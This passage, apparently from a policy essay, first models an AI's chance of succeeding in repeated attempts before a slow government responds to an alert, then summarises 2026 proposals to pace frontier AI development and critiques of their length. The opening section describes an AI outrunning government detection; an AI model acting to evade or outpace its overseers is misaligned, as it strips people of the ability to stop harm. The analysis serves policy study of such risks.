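| 3 days | 51% | 98% |
| 15 days | 57% | Over 99% |

The AI's speed matters here only because the government is slow to act on the alert. Poor forecasts still reduce the AI's chance of success. If only one attempt in 1,000 would succeed and the government takes one day to act, the chance at 100 attempts a day falls from 82% to 18%. Making ten times as many attempts raises it to only 67%, because the extra attempts also alert the government sooner.

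### Proposals to slow the faster side

Governments could also lengthen the AI's cycle, much as Boyd advised a side to stretch out its opponent's time. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into principles for legislation, including the wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

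Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the wait but thinks it is too short. His group's model predicts that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates with wide ranges, and they generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Lifland thinks making AI safe would take many years of slower progress. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so he wants a pause followed by an international agreement.

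Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models follow, in which case the waits would total 84 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep using older models in the meantime.

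How much a wait helps also depends on what people have ready when it starts. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, but it had needed five months to build the network for the test. Even a 90-day wait would be too short to build another test like it, though it would leave plenty of time to run an existing one.
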